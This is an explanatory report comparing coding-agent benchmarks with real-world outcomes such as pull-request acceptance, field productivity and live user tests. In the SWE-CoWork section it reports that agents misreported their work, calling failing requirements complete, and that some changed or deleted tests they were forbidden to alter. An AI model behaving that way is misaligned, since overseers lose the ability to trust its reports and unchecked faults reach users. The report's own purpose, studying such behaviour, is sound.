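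In one task, a company's invoices are going out without tax. Some businesses on its platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Some customers are exempt whichever rule applies. The agent has to get address-based rates from an outside tax service, and the invoice must still go out if the service rejects the address. Once a customer has paid, the server must report the sale to the tax service under the same invoice number. This is ordinary back-end work for a web business, and most of the difficulty is in the business rules.

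Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and harness in September 2026, giving each one eight attempts at each of ten tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored highest, at 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex at 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gemini CLI at 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lowest, at 16.2%, although it had passed every task in Supabase's suite a month earlier.

Ten tasks are a very small sample. Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra is 31 successful attempts to 27. If its 80 attempts were independent, Fable 5.1's score would have a standard error of about 5 points. But repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent. In the extreme case, where Fable 5.1 either always solves a given task or never does, the effective sample size is ten, the standard error is 15 points, and its success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 69%.

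Real-SWE's low scores also can't be attributed to private code alone, because its tasks are larger than Supabase's and their instructions leave more for the agent to discover. Specific Labs describes the instructions as slightly underspecified but requires every tested behaviour to be stated or reasonably discoverable. Outsiders can't easily check whether the tasks meet that requirement, because the code is private. Real-SWE gives better evidence than most benchmarks of how agents perform on real company code, but the changes were judged by its own automatic grader, and the companies' engineers didn't decide whether to accept them.

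### Requirements that colleagues hold

The clinic's developer would rarely find every requirement in one document. The doctor might know that receptionists must not see medical notes, and the bookkeeper might know that cancelled appointments must stay on record for invoicing. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests agents under similar conditions. It has 101 assignments in 101 real repositories, covering 11 programming languages and 12 kinds of application. In each assignment, the agent joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues and receives a short handoff note.

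*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade article, reports that the note averages just over 200 words. The remaining requirements are scattered among about six colleagues, a project board, documents and old chats, some of which contradict one another. The agent has eight hours to collect the requirements, write and test the code, and leave a handoff note of its own. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes.

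| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually sent its colleagues no messages, so it learned only about 2% of the requirements they held.

Poor communication explains only part of the result. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, it passed nearly 79% of the tests but still completed only eight assignments. With so few successes, the experiment could have missed an improvement of several percentage points. Still, the agent evidently got something wrong in most assignments even with a full description.

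Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Colleagues asked it to wait in 450 cases, and in 153 of those it never asked again. Of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement, 56% involved a requirement that the agent knew about but implemented wrongly.

Opus 5.5 also reported 826 requirements as complete, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. On Multi-step SWE, 26% of the steps that the same model reported as complete had failed. The two benchmarks have different tasks and builders, so their similar results are good evidence that a person should check this agent's reports. A reviewer would also object that agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that prohibited changes to existing tests.

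SWE-CoWork has 101 assignments, a much broader sample than Real-SWE. GPT-6 Astra completed 8% of them, and its completion rate on similar work probably lies between about 4% and 15%. A human completion rate under the same conditions would show whether 8% is poor. The reference solutions add an average of nearly 3,000 lines of production code in 60 files, and few human engineers would finish that in eight hours.

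The colleagues are also simulated by a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents in a similar simulated organisation, warns that simulated colleagues may be more cooperative or patient than people. If so, real offices would be harder for agents. But a person who says "give me an hour" sometimes returns with the answer without being reminded, which would make a real office easier for an agent that forgets to ask again.

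Agents don't always score low in simulated companies. *ORGWorld* (Wong, December 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of 56 simulated workdays, which involved general office tasks and 15 colleagues. Both the model and the work differ from those in SWE-CoWork, so the comparison can't show how much of SWE-CoWork's difficulty comes from programming.

### When two benchmarks disagree

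In Tran and colleagues' comparison, MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.8 points apart on SWE-bench. On Vibe Code Bench, MiniMax M2.5 scored 14.9%, which was 42.7 points below Opus 4.6. The larger gap is about eight times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. The two benchmarks must therefore depend on different abilities or conditions.

SWE-bench contains mostly small repairs to well-known public projects, and models may have memorized some of the solutions, which could bring a weaker model's score close to a stronger one's. Vibe Code Bench magnifies differences in reliability, because one fault in the login or configuration can make every workflow fail. Among its five lowest-scoring models, which include MiniMax M2.5, 73.2% of applications scored zero.

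The conditions weren't equal either. MiniMax M2.5 had no usable vision in its browser, so it couldn't see the pages it had built. When Tran and colleagues turned vision off for three other models in a test on 20 applications, the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell and that of Opus 4.6 hardly changed, but all three still did better than the open-weight models. Lack of vision is therefore unlikely to account for most of the gap.

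None of this shows which benchmark is closer to real work. Two engineers might get nearly the same mark on a code-reading exam but very different marks on a typing test. The typing test separates them better, but nobody would hire on that basis. Only an outside measure can show whether a large gap in scores matters. For these two models, that measure could be the share of their changes that engineers at several web companies accept when both models work on the same requests.

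The pair is also a selective example. Tran and colleagues chose it from the 120 possible pairs among the 16 models they tested, to show that their benchmark separates models well. A correlation across all 16 models would be better evidence of how often the two benchmarks disagree.

### Acceptance in public repositories

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes a dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) wrote for more than 61,000 public repositories over six months. According to Gorinova and colleagues, the projects accepted between 35% and 64% of the pull requests, while the leading scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 70%.

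The two percentages measure different things, although Gorinova and colleagues present the difference as a gap between benchmarks and practice. A benchmark task always calls for a solution, whereas a project owner may reject good code because the feature is no longer needed, or because an agent made three versions and the owner wanted one. Projects also accept trivial changes, such as spelling corrections, that would be too easy for a benchmark. Human work is rejected too, and METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human changes that their own projects had once merged. A better comparison would be between the acceptance rates of agents and of human contributors making similar changes to the same repositories.

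Accepted changes may also have had little scrutiny, so a project that merges most of its agents' changes doesn't necessarily have good agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had at least one formal review by a person other than the author. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it probably comes from a small number of very prolific contributors.

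### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the field study closest to web applications. It covers 802 developers at a company that sells an online customer-support platform. The platform's core is a Ruby system from 2012, and newer services use TypeScript, Python and Go. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

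The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with continued use. The company came close to its goal in the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written. With strict controls for company-wide changes, the researchers estimated that AI raised output by about 50%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

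The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, as did repairs after merging. This is some of the best available evidence that agents can contribute to a working web product without an obvious fall in quality, at least when engineers direct them. But review changed at the same time. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automatic reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Reverts also reflect only the faults that somebody noticed, so a missing ownership check like the one in version A of the clinic's code could remain in production for years.

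The study also indirectly tests whether benchmark gains carry over to developers' output. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were all released during the study, and the last two were widely seen as large advances in agents' coding ability. If the gains carried over directly, developers who used AI should have increased their lead in output after these releases, but He and colleagues found no clear increase after any of them. However, the company's records don't show which model each developer used, and the company adopted new models some time after their release, so a real effect could easily be hidden.

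Most of the gains were in repositories created since 2022, with very little in older ones. Benchmarks that use new, tidy applications could therefore mislead a company whose main product is 14 years old. Pull requests in an old system may also be slower for reasons unrelated to the agent's skill, such as longer approval processes.

The company was an especially favourable setting for AI tools, with no limits on their use. Its figures measure people and agents working together, so they don't show how often an agent succeeds alone, which is what Vibe Code Bench reports.

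### Replit's live experiments

Replit may have the data to link a web-application score to real use, because it tests its agent both on ViBench and with live users. ZenML, a company that makes machine-learning tools, summarizes Replit's methods in *Closing the Loop* (2026). It reports that the live experiments measure, among other things, whether users continue working, what they spend, how they feel about the result, and whether they publish an application.

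Replit's president has presented ViBench in a talk as a predictor of performance in production, but Anthropic's notice for the talk gives no figures. ZenML is more cautious, reporting that some updates looked promising in controlled tests and then made results worse for real users, so Replit tests most changes to the agent both in controlled tests and with real users. Neither source reports how often the two kinds of test give the same result.

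Live results are hard to interpret as well. If users' sessions get longer, the agent may be doing more useful work or may be stuck in a loop. Replit therefore also groups records of real sessions by what went wrong. In one case, it found that the setup of new projects was failing for a small but growing number of users, which wasn't visible in the overall figures. An agent proposed a fix, and Replit used ViBench to check that the fix didn't break ordinary builds.

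Replit could publish a useful test of ViBench's predictive validity without revealing much about its product. For each change to the agent over a year, it would list the change in the ViBench score and the change in the share of users who published an application. If updates that raised the score by five points usually raised that share too, the score would help predict results for Replit's customers. The list would have to include updates that Replit rejected because of a low score, or the comparison would cover only updates that had done well on the benchmark.

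Another experiment with live users suggests that such a comparison is practical. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), users rated different versions of a coding agent from 1 to 5, and the researchers collected at least 150 ratings for each version in two or three weeks. Changing the model affected the ratings more than the two changes to the harness did. The ratings measure satisfaction, and a user may be very satisfied with an application that exposes every user's records.

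### The missing link to later defects

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to relate agents' scores on web-application benchmarks to later defects, incidents or accepted work, so it is unknown how well the scores predict these outcomes.

Outcomes such as reverts, incidents and customer complaints best show how good an agent's work is, as Gorinova and colleagues point out, but they arrive late and are hard to trace to one change. If the clinic's calendar fails in June, the cause might be the agent's March migration, a developer's edit in April or a sudden rise in bookings. By then, two newer versions of the model that wrote the migration may also have been released.

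On Vibe Code Bench's December leaderboard, first and seventeenth place are only nine points apart. Among agents this close, even a valid score would correlate weakly with later defects, because differences between companies and projects would be much larger than differences between agents. A study would need to include weaker agents, which few companies would choose to use. It would also need enough agents, because with only eight, a correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance.

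A convincing study could randomly assign requests at several web companies to agents with a wide range of benchmark scores. Engineers would review the changes without knowing which agent wrote them, and researchers would count faults over the next six months. Without random assignment, companies might give the strongest agents the hardest work, which would make those agents look worse than they are.

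A smaller study could start now with the applications that Tran and colleagues published. Experienced web developers could review a sample as METR's maintainers did, alongside applications written by people, and decide whether they would deploy each one. They could read the permission rules, try to open one user's records from another user's account, and estimate how long repairs would take. This would show whether professionals are more likely to accept applications with higher scores. Learning whether those applications keep working once people depend on them would take much longer.
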